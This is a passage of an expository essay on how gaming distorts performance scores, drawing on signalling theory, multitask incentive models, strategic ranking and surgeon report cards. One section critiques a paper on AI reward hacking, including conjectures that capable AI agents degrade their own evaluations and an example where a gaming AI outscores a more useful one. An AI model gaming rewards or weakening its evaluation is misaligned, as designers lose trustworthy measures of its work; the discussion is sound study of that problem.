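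Suppose only the head teacher sees the test results, ρ is 0 and G is 1. She picks the better of two teachers 75% of the time. Then the local authority publishes the results, and private tutoring agencies start to recruit from the top of the list. If this doubles what a point of score is worth to a teacher, G rises to 2 and the head teacher's accuracy falls to 65%, even though the test and the teachers are the same. The agencies benefit because they had no information before and can now also choose correctly 65% of the time.

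When ρ is −0.5, publication benefits nobody. The head teacher's accuracy falls from 67% to 50%, and the agencies also get a score that is no better than chance.

Nothing like this happens when all agents game equally, because they then respond to the extra stakes by the same amount.

Feller and Schäfer describe a parallel in finance. In their model, employers use a firm's financial reports to judge its manager's talent, so she manipulates the reports to impress them. Investors use the same reports to value the firm. If they are unsure how much she cares about impressing employers, they can't correct for the manipulation, and the reports become less useful to them. More uncertainty about how much the manager contributes to the firm's value can make the reports even less useful to investors, presumably because employers then have more to learn from them.

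### Adding noise

The results so far leave out e. If noise is unrelated to both quality and gaming, and N is its standard deviation divided by that of quality, the correlation becomes

r = (1 + ρG) / √(1 + G² + 2ρG + N²).

Noise doesn't change the numerator, so it weakens a score but can't turn a helpful score into a misleading one or vice versa. The reversal still comes at G = −1/ρ. The next table repeats the calculation with noise that varies as much as quality does (N = 1), again assuming normality.

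| Quality-gaming correlation | G = 0 | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = +0.5 | 75% | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| ρ = 0 | 75% | 70% | 63% | 58% |
| ρ = −0.5 | 75% | 62% | 50% | 41% |

The top row is an exception to the rule that a larger gaming ratio lowers accuracy. When better agents also tend to be better gamers, gaming widens the score gaps between good and bad agents, so the noise matters less. Moderate gaming can therefore improve the ranking when the test is noisy and ρ is positive. (Economists usually study an extreme case, in which better agents always find it easier to raise their scores.) In this example, accuracy rises only slightly, from 75% to a peak of about 77% at G = 2/3, and is back to 75% by G = 2. This doesn't account for any downsides of the gaming.

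Noise may also be related to quality. If the head teacher gives the most difficult classes to her best teachers, their results suffer for reasons that have nothing to do with teaching or coaching. Suppose each extra point of quality comes with bad luck that lowers the score by a quarter of a point. The numerator becomes 0.75 + ρG, and at ρ = −0.5 the score becomes useless at G = 1.5 instead of 2. Such bad luck could mislead the evaluator even if the teachers were honest, but gaming leaves less margin for it.

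### Unequal stakes and gains that depend on quality

In the linear model, all agents face the same stakes, and an agent's gain from gaming depends on gaming ability but not on quality. If either assumption fails, the formula for r still holds, provided that G and ρ describe gaming gains rather than gaming abilities. Gains and abilities can differ a lot. Suppose gaming ability is unrelated to quality, but weak teachers fear for their jobs and strong ones don't. A higher score matters more to the weak teachers, so they coach more, and gains are negatively correlated with quality even though abilities are not.

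Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. Suppose that coaching closes half of the gap between a class's honest result and a maximum of 100. A teacher of quality 60 gains 20 points and one of quality 80 gains 10. Quality and gains are perfectly negatively correlated (ρ = −1), but the scores of 80 and 90 are still in the right order. This agrees with the formula, which gives r = 1 when ρ = −1 and G is below 1. However, gaming has halved the differences between teachers' scores, so noise can change their order more easily, just as it could after everyone's effort was halved in the case where effort multiplied talent.

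### When a few agents cheat heavily

The formula for r uses only variances and a correlation, so it holds for any distribution. Converting r to pairwise accuracy requires normality, and so does the claim that a lower r makes a score worse for every purpose. Frankel and Kartik note that without normality, a lower r means only that a straight-line estimate of quality has a larger error.

The arcsine formula can greatly understate accuracy when a few agents cheat heavily. Suppose that one teacher in ten corrects pupils' answers and gains 50 points, that the others gain nothing, and that cheating is unrelated to quality. Quality has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, as before, and there is no noise. The gains have a standard deviation of 15, so G is 1.5 and r is 0.55, for which the formula gives a pairwise accuracy of 69%. The true figure is about 91%. In 82% of pairs, both teachers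 are honest or both cheat, and the score ranks them perfectly. In the other 18%, the cheat almost always scores higher but is the better teacher only half the time.

For most pairs, the score is a much better guide than the formula suggests, but among high scorers it is much worse. A teacher who scores 80 is probably honest, and her expected quality is 75. To score 90, an honest teacher would have to be three and a half standard deviations above average, whereas a cheat needs a quality of only 40, so the expected quality of a teacher who scores 90 is about 43. In this range the higher score indicates the worse teacher, even though cheating is unrelated to quality. With normal distributions and a ρ of zero, that could not happen at any level of gaming.

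## When gaming itself reveals quality

In the linear model, the head teacher cannot infer quality from a score because teachers of equal quality game by different amounts. This problem disappears if the cost of gaming depends only on quality, because the amount a teacher games is then evidence of her quality. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that such evidence can be perfect even when the activity that produces it is useless.

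### Spence's argument

Spence considered employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see her education. His argument requires that education take money, time or effort, and that more productive applicants need less of these to get it. He calls the second condition the critical assumption. Applicants must also know how much they would need, so in effect they know their own quality, unlike Holmstrom's managers.

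In Spence's example, weak applicants produce 1 for an employer and strong ones produce 2. Acquiring y units of education costs a weak applicant y and a strong one y/2, and adds nothing to what either produces. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant who met the requirement would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she does better to skip the education and take the wage of 1. A strong applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she meets it. Employers find that educated workers produce 2 and the others 1, so they have no reason to change what they pay. In the simple model's terms, the score consists entirely of gaming gain, yet it separates strong applicants from weak ones without error.

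Any requirement y* between 1 and 2 works, because weak applicants stay away if 2 − y* < 1 and strong ones meet it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. A requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each strong applicant 0.95 instead of 0.55. Even at 1.1, everyone is worse off than if employers could not observe education. Employers would then pay all applicants the average of 1.5, whereas with the requirement the weak get 1 and the strong keep 1.45 after the cost of education. The strong benefit from signalling only if they are scarce enough. If they made up a fifth of applicants, the average wage would be 1.2, which is less than the 1.45 they keep by signalling.

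These premises make separation possible, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose employers pay 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Even a weak applicant gains by spending 0.4 to earn 0.5 more, so everybody meets the requirement. Workers then produce 1.5 on average, as employers expected, so the requirement can last indefinitely even though it doesn't distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Separation also fails if education comes only in blocks of one unit or three. Three units cost a strong applicant more than the extra pay, and one unit costs too little to deter a weak one.

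### The single-crossing condition

Economists call the general version of Spence's critical assumption single crossing. If C(a, q) is what it costs an agent of quality q to reach level a of the activity, the condition is

∂²C/∂a∂q < 0,

which means that each further unit of the activity costs a better agent less. The name comes from a graph of reward against activity. A curve through all the combinations that an agent likes equally well is flatter for a better agent, so her curve and a worse agent's can cross only once.

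If Brown thinks the extra reward for moving from a lower level to a higher one is worth the effort, Adams must think so too, because the same move takes her less effort. A better agent therefore never chooses a lower level than a worse one, though both may choose the same level, as when everybody met the requirement of 0.4. Frankel and Kartik note that, under the standard form of the condition, there is also an equilibrium in which agents of different quality always choose different levels, so an evaluator can infer an agent's exact quality from the level chosen.

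Suppose the two teachers still gain w · m · γ from gaming, but mγ now equals q − 10 for every teacher. Adams's mγ is still 50, and Brown's is 40. At stakes of 0.4, Adams gains 20 points and scores 80, while Brown gains 16 and scores 66. Every score equals 1.4q − 4, so the head teacher can add 4 and divide by 1.4 to recover the true qualities of 60 and 50. Gaming also widens the gap between the teachers' scores from 10 points to 14. If noise varies as much as quality, pairwise accuracy therefore rises from 75% without gaming to 80% at these stakes, and to 85% at stakes of 1.

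In the example above, quality completely determines gaming ability, so the score depends only on quality. A positive correlation between quality and gaming ability is a weaker condition. If ρ is 0.5, good teachers tend to be good at gaming, but two teachers of the same quality can still gain different amounts from it, so no formula can recover their quality from their scores.

Single crossing concerns differences in cost, so a signal doesn't necessarily fail when it gets cheaper for everyone. If education became ten times cheaper for all applicants in Spence's example, a requirement between 10 and 20 units would separate them just as well as the old one. But a cover letter can only be so polished, and once weak applicants can easily reach that limit, strong ones can't distinguish themselves by going further. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that AI tools let applicants on Freelancer,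 an online labour platform, write more polished and tailored letters with less effort, and that the letters became less informative about the applicants. The limit on polish may help to explain this. Employers had begun to give the letters less weight within the study's six months.

### When gaming ability is worth having

Some evaluators value gaming ability as well as quality, such as a college that wants students who are good at studying for tests. Frankel and Kartik represent such an evaluator by a weight κ (kappa) on gaming ability, so that what she wants to know is

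(1 − κ)q + κγ.

The next table shows how often the higher-scoring of two agents is better by this combined standard. The figures are calculated for the case where quality and gaming ability are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally spread, with no noise.

| Weight on gaming ability | G = 0 | G = 1 | G = 2 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0 | 100% | 75% | 65% | 58% |
| κ = 1/4 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 68% |
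| κ = 1/2 | 75% | 100% | 90% | 83% |
| κ = 4/5 | 58% | 83% | 93% | 100% |

Some gaming helps an evaluator choose between agents if she places a small value on gaming ability. Accuracy is highest when the gaming ratio G equals κ/(1 − κ), because the score then mixes the two traits in the proportion she wants. At κ = 1/4, for example, accuracy reaches 100% at G = 1/3 and falls beyond that. The best ratio rises with κ, so an evaluator who cares mostly about gaming ability wants agents to game a lot.

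This affects how strongly she should react to the score, because her reaction sets the stakes. Suppose she starts from the weight that gives the best estimates once agents have adjusted their gaming to it. If κ is small, Frankel and Kartik show that she does better by committing to a lower weight, which reduces gaming and makes the score a better guide to quality. Above a threshold she should commit to a higher weight instead. When the two traits are uncorrelated, the threshold is

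κ = 1 − (√(1 + 4m) − 1)/(2m),

which is 0.38 for a manipulability m of 1 and exactly one half for an m of 2. Surprisingly, it doesn't depend on how much agents differ in either trait.

A college would need evidence that skill at preparing for the test carries over to its courses. Frankel and Kartik suggest only that it could. If students' gaming ability comes from a tutor they won't have in college, κ should be close to zero.

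### When money makes gaming cheap

The tutor also poses a problem for Spence's argument, since differences in cost may come from wealth or access rather than quality. Spence raised the question of costs that vary between groups but left it open. Suppose we add to his example that growing up in a wealthy family halves the cost of education. A weak applicant from a wealthy family then has a cost of y/2, the same as a strong applicant from a poor family. The two face the same choice, so no requirement can attract one and deter the other.

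*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) models this problem for an evaluator who must apply the same published pass mark to everyone. Candidates belong to an advantaged or a disadvantaged group, and gaming is easier for the advantaged group. A candidate games only if this gets her over the mark and is worth it to her.

For example, suppose everyone with an honest score of 60 or more deserves to pass, and that advantaged candidates find it worthwhile to inflate their scores by up to 20 points and disadvantaged candidates by up to 10. A pass mark of 80 would be perfect for the advantaged group, and one of 70 for the disadvantaged group. At a compromise of 75, advantaged candidates with honest scores between 55 and 60 pass undeservedly, while disadvantaged candidates between 60 and 65 fail undeservedly. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that,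 however the evaluator weighs the two kinds of error, her best pass mark never wrongly fails an advantaged candidate or wrongly passes a disadvantaged one. The same is true when she combines several measures, if the burden of gaming rises in proportion to the change in each measure. Knowing how large that burden is for everyone does not help her unless she can also see which group a candidate belongs to and is allowed to act on it.

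Hu and colleagues found cases in which the obvious remedy, subsidising gaming for the disadvantaged group, harms both groups. In one of them, honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and candidates deserve to pass if their honest score is at least 0.4 in the advantaged group or 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the evaluator sets the pass mark at 0.398. She then makes no mistakes about the disadvantaged group but wrongly passes advantaged candidates with honest scores between 0.272 and 0.4. If she can subsidise, she pays 44% of the disadvantaged group's gaming costs and raises the pass mark to 0.546. She then makes no mistakes about the advantaged group but wrongly fails disadvantaged candidates with honest scores between 0.3 and 0.348.

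Even the disadvantaged candidates who still pass are worse off. One with an honest score of 0.35 spent 0.47 on gaming before the subsidy and 0.99 after it, as fractions of what passing is worth. The harm comes from the higher pass mark, so an evaluator could avoid it by promising not to raise the mark. Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist but not how common they are. They also show that, in some cases, both groups and the evaluator would prefer that nobody could game.

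### Competing for a fixed number of places

Anyone who reaches a pass mark gets through, but applicants to a college compete for a fixed number of places. Liu, Garg and Borgs (2022) model this competition in *Strategic ranking*. An applicant's score is her skill multiplied by a function of her effort, and her chance of admission depends only on her rank. They assume that the school values high scores in themselves, so effort is not pure gaming.

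When all applicants face the same costs, effort doesn't change who gets in. Each applicant has the same chance of admission as she would if everyone were ranked by skill. Applicants still have to work, because anyone who stopped would lose her place to someone just below her.

Effort can use up much of what a place is worth to an applicant. In one of their numerical settings, the school admits the top fifth, skill is evenly spread, the score is proportional to skill times the square root of effort, and effort e reduces an applicant's utility by e². For the weakest applicant admitted, effort uses up the entire value of her place. For the strongest, it uses up 41%, because she needs less effort to reach the same score. Together, the admitted applicants lose 65% of the value of their places this way. They all end up with the same score, so it selects the right fifth of applicants but doesn't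 rank them within it.

If the school instead held a lottery among the top two fifths, giving each applicant a 50% chance, the spending would fall to 39% of the value of the places. But half the places would go to applicants outside the top fifth. In general, Liu and colleagues find that applicants as a group are best off under a pure lottery. A school that sets a single cut-off and admits everyone above it with the same probability gets the highest scores by not using a lottery. With three levels of admission probability, some randomness can also benefit the school.

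Unequal schooling changes who gets in. Suppose half the applicants come from poorly equipped schools, where the same skill and effort produce a score 20% lower. In the numerical setting above, admitting the top fifth then takes 29% of the well-equipped group and only 11% of the other, though the two groups are equally skilled. The lottery among the top two fifths raises the poorly equipped group's admission rate to 17%, and a pure lottery raises it to 20%. Liu and colleagues prove that a pure lottery always gives the disadvantaged group better access than any such cut-off, and that it closes the gap in welfare between equally skilled applicants from the two groups.

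### Accuracy, fairness and waste

If wealth lowers the cost of gaming for reasons unrelated to quality, the score becomes less accurate, and Spence's argument no longer justifies relying on it. Unfairness and wasted effort don't refute his argument, because both can occur even when the score is perfectly accurate. In the strategic ranking example with equal costs, the school admits exactly the right applicants, but their effort uses up most of the value of their places. A pure lottery wastes no effort and treats both groups alike, but it gives the school no information about skill.

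An evaluator therefore has to decide how much she values accuracy. Frankel and Kartik treat the cost of gaming as a separate objective, and a government that cares about what citizens spend on qualifying for a benefit should give a gameable score less weight than it would if it cared only about accuracy. Spence pointed out that sorting also has social value when it puts the right people into the right jobs. With equal numbers of strong and weak applicants and a requirement of 1.1, signalling costs an average of 0.275 per applicant, so it benefits society only if better matching raises average output by more than that. At a requirement of 1.9, the same sorting would have to raise average output by more than 0.475.

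## When the score rewards the wrong work

In most of the examples so far, gaming raised an agent's score without changing her quality. But much of what people call gaming is real work of the wrong kind, which changes what the agent delivers as well as how she scores. A teacher who spends the year on arithmetic because it is on the test does teach her pupils arithmetic, but they write fewer essays.

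### Tasks that compete for attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised exams test. In the paper's model, an agent divides her effort among several tasks. The evaluator values all of them but can measure only some.

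Suppose a teacher can work on basic skills and on thinking skills, and the test covers only the first. Let V₁ and V₂ be what one more unit of each is worth to the school, and let D be the number of units of thinking skills she drops for each unit of basic skills she adds. If she doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

w = V₁ − D · V₂.

D equals C₁₂/C₂₂, where C₁₂ is how fast her marginal cost of teaching thinking skills rises as she works more on basic skills, and C₂₂ is how fast it rises as she works more on thinking skills.

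If thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills and D is one half, the best bonus is zero. A more precise test would not change this, because the problem is what the test leaves out. With a larger D the formula gives a negative bonus, but a teacher who can lower her pupils' results without any downside to herself would do so, and the best bonus is again zero. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, D is negative and the bonus should exceed V₁.

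Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder who remodels a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail, and without that attention the job is worthless to her. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all of his attention away from detail, so a fixed wage is best even if he doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that he enjoys working up to a point, so he will do some work without a bonus. It also assumes that an hour on either task takes the same effort, which is why he switches completely, whereas the response in the formula for teachers is gradual.

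The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about how firms set pay. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. This fits the model, because a franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and has a reason to look after it. But it doesn't show that the managers would have neglected their restaurants if the chains had paid them by sales.

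### The angle between score and value

Later economists looked for a single number to describe how badly a score misdirects effort. Baker published a model of imperfect performance measures in 1992, and in 1994 Feltham and Xie published a linear model of what they called congruity, the match between a measure and the evaluator's objective. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) characterised a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Budde (2006) derives the main result in a few lines in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*.

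Let the vector **a** list how much of each kind of work the agent does beyond what she would do without a bonus. The work is worth **f**·**a** to the evaluator and adds **g**·**a** to the score, where **f** and **g** are lists of weights. (The bold **g** is not the gaming gain.) The work costs the agent ½|**a**|², and she earns a bonus of w per point. She therefore maximises

w(**g**·**a**) − ½|**a**|²

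and chooses **a** = w**g**. Her effort follows the weights in the score, and a larger bonus makes her do more without changing the proportions. The surplus, meaning the value of the work minus its cost, is

w(**f**·**g**) − ½w²|**g**|².

The best bonus is w = **f**·**g**/|**g**|². Substituting it gives

surplus = ½(**f**·**g**)²/|**g**|² = ½|**f**|² cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between **f** and **g**. An evaluator who could dictate the work would ask for **a** = **f** and obtain ½|**f**|², so the best bonus achieves a share cos²θ of the possible surplus. That share is 75% at an angle of 30 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90 degrees.

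Suppose basic skills and thinking skills are equally valuable, so that **f** = (1, 1), and the test covers only basic skills, so that **g** = (1, 0). The angle between **f** and **g** is 45 degrees. At the best bonus of 1, the teacher does one extra unit of work on basic skills, which is worth 1 and costs her ½, leaving a surplus of ½. If she had also done one extra unit on thinking skills, the total would have been worth 2 and cost 1, for a surplus of 1. Half the possible surplus is therefore lost. More is lost if the bonus is set too high. The surplus is zero at a bonus of 2 and −1.5 at a bonus of 3.

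In this example, the teacher's work on one task makes the other neither easier nor harder. Budde shows that the share depends on that assumption. In his example, work on each task makes the other easier, and the share rises from one half to three quarters. It rises equally for the teacher if her tasks affect each other in the same way. If work on each task instead makes the other harder to the same degree, the share falls to one quarter, because the bonus then reduces her work on thinking skills below its usual level. An evaluator who knows only what a test covers therefore can't tell how much harm it will do.

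Noise plays a different part here than in a ranking. When the agent dislikes risk, the surplus shrinks by a further factor of

1 / (1 + Aσ²/|**g**|²),

where A measures her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. If A is zero, noise costs nothing. A score with an angle of zero and enormous noise then gives perfect incentives, yet it picks the better of two agents barely more than half the time.

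### Why correlation is a poor guide to incentives

Someone who wants to check a score will usually ask how closely it correlates with the results she cares about. A high correlation can come from outside events that move both. Let a₁ be a teacher's work on explaining ideas and a₂ her work on drilling, and let

value = a₁ + z + u

score = a₂ + z + e,

where z is the strength of the pupils who happen to be in her class that year. If z has a variance of 9, u and e each have a variance of 1, and all teachers do the same work, the correlation between score and value across classes is 0.9. But **f** is (1, 0) and **g** is (0, 1), so the angle is 90 degrees, and a bonus for the score would buy nothing except drilling. The score is also useless for deciding which teacher to keep, since the strong pupils may be in someone else's class next year.

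In the opposite case, a score gives poor incentives but sorts agents well. Suppose Adams would normally teach 35 points of basic skills and 25 of thinking skills, and Brown would teach 28 and 22. Their qualities are 60 and 50, as before. Because the test covers only basic skills, each teaches 10 more points of those and 14 fewer of thinking skills. Adams scores 45 and Brown 38, so the head teacher keeps the better teacher, but each class learns four points less than it normally would.

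This works because Adams is better at both tasks. If the two skills are equally valuable and equally spread, and c is the correlation between them across teachers, a noiseless test of one skill correlates with quality at

r = √((1 + c)/2).

With normal distributions, the test picks the better of two teachers 83% of the time at c = 0.5 and 75% of the time when the skills are unrelated. Even at c = −0.5 it picks the better one 67% of the time, because the skill it measures is half of what the head teacher wants.

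These figures assume that all teachers shift their effort by the same amount. If they don't, misdirected work can do more damage than coaching that leaves quality unchanged. Suppose that score and value would agree perfectly if nobody shifted effort, and that each point a teacher gains by shifting reduces the overall value to her pupils by half a point. Suppose also that the amount of shifting varies across teachers as much as quality does and is unrelated to it. The higher-scoring of two teachers then delivers more value only 60% of the time, compared with 75% if shifting were harmless. If shifting varies twice as much as quality, the figure falls to 40%, so the lower-scoring teacher is usually the better choice. This reversal requires a negative correlation, which shifting creates by raising the score and lowering the value a teacher delivers.

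The head teacher may not care about this if the permanent post involves no test. Adams and Brown would presumably go back to normal teaching, and she would want to know how good they are at that.

### Surgeons' report cards

Surgeons whose results are public can improve them by operating better or by operating on healthier patients. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates from coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Analysts adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were.

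Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) compared these two states with the rest of the country in *Is More Information Better*. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for all elderly patients admitted with a heart attack and all those who had a bypass. Most bypasses are elective, so surgeons can choose among patients. But a heart attack is an emergency, so publishing bypass results should hardly affect who arrives with one. Heart attack patients therefore show what happened to people who might have needed a bypass, including those who didn't get one.

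Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients had been by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. Once report cards began, bypass patients' earlier spending fell by 4 to 5% relative to other states, depending on the assumed starting date. Heart attack patients showed no such fall. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients were about as likely to have a bypass as before, or about one percentage point less likely when compared only with neighbouring states. They also had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative procedure.

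The healthier patients gained no measurable benefit from the extra operations. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Deaths rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did patients more harm than good, at least in the short run.

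Only two states had the policy, and the data cover at most its first four years, so the findings call for caution. When Dranove and colleagues allowed the two states to follow a trend of their own, the worse outcomes remained but the changes in treatment did not. That weakens the case that surgeons' choice of patients caused the harm.

### The dispute over risk adjustment

Earlier studies of New York were much more favourable. Hannan and colleagues in 1994, and Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found large falls in deaths after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at patients who had a bypass, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this fall to healthier patients rather than better surgery.

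The disagreement is about whether risk adjustment can remove the effect of patient selection. Analysts can adjust only for what their records contain. A record may state only that a patient has diabetes, while the surgeon can see how severe it is. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein, cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. But neither the survey nor the fall in earlier spending shows that the official adjustment failed, because the clinical records it used may have captured much of the same change.

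Even perfect risk adjustment may leave surgeons with reasons to avoid sick patients. Dranove and colleagues point out that adjustment that is right on average can still leave a surgeon exposed to a few unlucky deaths, which can ruin a reputation. They also argue that if skill matters less for healthy patients, weak surgeons can hide their lack of skill by treating them.

Suppose a good surgeon loses 1% of healthier patients and 6% of sicker ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1.5% and 12%. If both treat equal numbers of each, their death rates are 3.5% and 6.75%. If the weak surgeon then cuts her share of sicker patients to one in ten, her death rate falls to 2.55%, and a report card without risk adjustment ranks her above the good surgeon.

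Suppose instead that the analysts adjust perfectly, by comparing each surgeon's deaths with the average of the two surgeons' rates for the same kinds of patients. The weak surgeon still looks slightly worse. In 200 operations she now loses about one more patient than expected, compared with about three before. One extra death could easily be chance, so her choice of patients has made the score less informative even though the adjustment is perfect.

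Report cards also seem to have changed which patients each hospital treated. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker on average relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues interpret this as better matching, assuming that teaching hospitals are better. If so, patients gained something, but any error in the risk adjustment then counts against the better hospitals. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that once results are public, patients choose surgeons while surgeons choose patients, which makes it hard for researchers to tell the two apart. Dranove and colleagues have no independent measure of surgeons' skill, and their study can't show how often the published rankings were wrong.

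### Reward hacking as a multitask problem

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for cases in which an AI system earns a high score from its evaluators without doing what they wanted. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, treat it as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem. The agent is an AI system with a limited budget of effort, such as computation. It divides the budget among N kinds of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. If w_i is what quality i is worth to the designer and r_i is its weight in the reward, the agent behaves as though its weights were

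λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for qualities that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)w_i for the rest.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the reward, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang present two propositions with corollaries as proved, and two further claims as conjectures. Some of the proofs establish less than the stated results.

| Claim | Status |
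|---|---|
| The agent puts too little effort into qualities that the evaluation omits | Proved, if omitted qualities have no weight in the reward |
| It puts too much effort into every quality that the reward overweights | Presented as proved, but false in some cases |
| The share of qualities covered falls towards zero as the agent gets more tools | Proved, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools |
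| Distortion therefore keeps growing with the number of tools | Presented as proved, but the proof has a gap |
| Wider evaluation and a lower λ reinforce each other | Supported only by an intuitive argument |
| Above some level of capability, agents start to degrade the evaluation itself | Conjecture |
| Over some range, a more capable agent serves the designer worse | Conjecture |

Wang and Huang take their first claim, the core of the paper, to show that reward hacking is inevitable under any finite evaluation. That goes too far, because in Baker's setting a single-number score causes no distortion if its weights match the designer's, which makes the angle between **f** and **g** zero. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that one number leaves most directions of behaviour uncontrolled, but an agent that maximises the right weighted sum has no reason to go in a wrong direction. In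 practice designers rarely know the right weights, so some distortion is likely. Its size depends on how wrong the weights are, not on how many numbers the evaluation produces.

A small example refutes the second claim. Let three qualities be equally valuable, with weights of 1, let each equal the square root of the effort spent on it, and let λ be one half. The reward gives the first quality a weight of 1.1, the second a weight of 10 and the third none. The first is overweighted, yet its share of effort falls from a third to 3.5%, because almost all the effort goes to the second. Whether a quality gains effort depends on how strongly the reward overweights it compared with the others.

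The argument about tools is based on the number of qualities to check. Each tool adds one, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. The proof relies on the assumption that lower coverage means greater distortion, which the first proposition doesn't establish. If most interactions matter little to the designer, coverage can fall sharply without much loss.

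The conjectures are about agents whose work is harder for evaluators to assess. Wang and Huang argue that a weak agent gains most from ordinary production, whereas a strong one has used up the easy gains there and may gain more by weakening the evaluation. They acknowledge that they haven't shown in general that the better strategy changes only once as agents get stronger. The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes giving the same model more tools and measuring what happens to the qualities that nobody evaluates.

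Wang and Huang analyse one agent at a time, but their model also applies to a choice between two agents. Suppose there are two equally valuable qualities, each again the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the first, with a reward weight of 1. One AI system has an effort budget of 1 and a λ of one half. It spends 80% of its effort on the first quality, scores 0.89 and delivers a total value of 1.34. A second system has an effort budget of 1.5 and a λ close to zero. It splits its effort evenly, scores 0.87 and delivers a total value of 1.73. An evaluator who compares their scores will choose the first system, even though the second delivers 29% more value.

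## Why picking the top scorer is the hardest case

Pairwise accuracy measures how often a score correctly ranks two agents drawn at random. Picking the best of a hundred agents by score is harder, because luck and gaming are most concentrated at the top of a long list. A score can rank 95% of pairs correctly and still put the wrong agent first nearly every time.

### When errors are normal

Suppose 100 teachers apply to the head teacher for one post, and nobody games the test. As before, the average quality is 55, and quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10. Her best estimate of an applicant's quality is again the midpoint between 55 and the applicant's score.

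The highest of the 100 scores is about 90 on average, which gives an estimated quality of 73. The winner's score is 35 points above average, but only half of that comes from quality and the rest is luck, so a head teacher who expected a 90 will be disappointed. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as the regressional type of Goodhart's law.

She should hire the top scorer all the same. The estimate rises with every point of score, so nobody else on the list has a higher expected quality. In general, if score and quality are jointly normal, the expected quality of the top scorer among n applicants is

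m + r · σ_q · E_n,

where m is average quality and E_n is the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100). A head teacher who could observe quality directly would have an r of 1 and would hire a teacher of quality 80 on average. With an r of 0.71, she gets 71% of the improvement that perfect information would bring, however long the list is. A longer list helps her, since the winner's expected quality is 66 with ten applicants and 73 with a hundred.

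When gaming gains are normally distributed, they lower r, but the top scorer remains the best choice unless r turns negative. At ρ = −0.5 and G = 4, without noise, r is −0.28. The top scorer's expected quality then falls from 51 among ten applicants to 48 among a hundred.

### A few cheats in a long list

Now suppose that the test has no noise, but one applicant in twenty, regardless of quality, cheats by correcting pupils' answers and gains 50 points. Nearly every cheat then outscores every honest applicant, yet pairwise accuracy is 95%, because few pairs contain both a cheat and an honest applicant.

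The top scorer is honest only if nobody on the list cheats, so the probability that she is a cheat is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Applicants | Chance that the top scorer is a cheat | Her expected quality | Her expected quality if all cheats tie | Average quality of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| 10 | 40% | 65 | 64 | 70 |
| 50 | 92% | 63 | 57 | 77 |
| 100 | 99% | 66 | 55 | 80 |

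The middle column shows that the head teacher does slightly worse with 50 applicants than with ten. The longer list contains better honest teachers, but it is also more likely to contain a cheat who outscores them all. With 100 applicants there are about five cheats, and she hires the best of them, so expected quality begins to recover. If every cheat reaches the maximum score, however, she can't tell them apart, and by 100 applicants her choice is about as good as picking at random.

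The example also fits the extremal type of Goodhart's law, since the relation between score and quality is roughly

q = s for scores up to 85

q = s − 50 for scores above 85.

A head teacher who compared test scores with teaching quality only among teachers scoring between 40 and 70 would find a perfect match and have no warning of what happens above 70.

Extremal failure can also occur without a sudden break, when an evaluator fits too simple a formula to ordinary scores. Suppose true quality is q = 55 + d − d²/50, where d is the score s minus 55. For scores between 50 and 60, the straight line q = s is never wrong by more than half a point. At a score of 95, it overestimates quality by 32 points, and a teacher with that score is worse than one who scores 80.

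### Cheating in Chicago

Some evidence supports the 5% rate. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had pupils' answers to every question on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes in grades 3 to 7.

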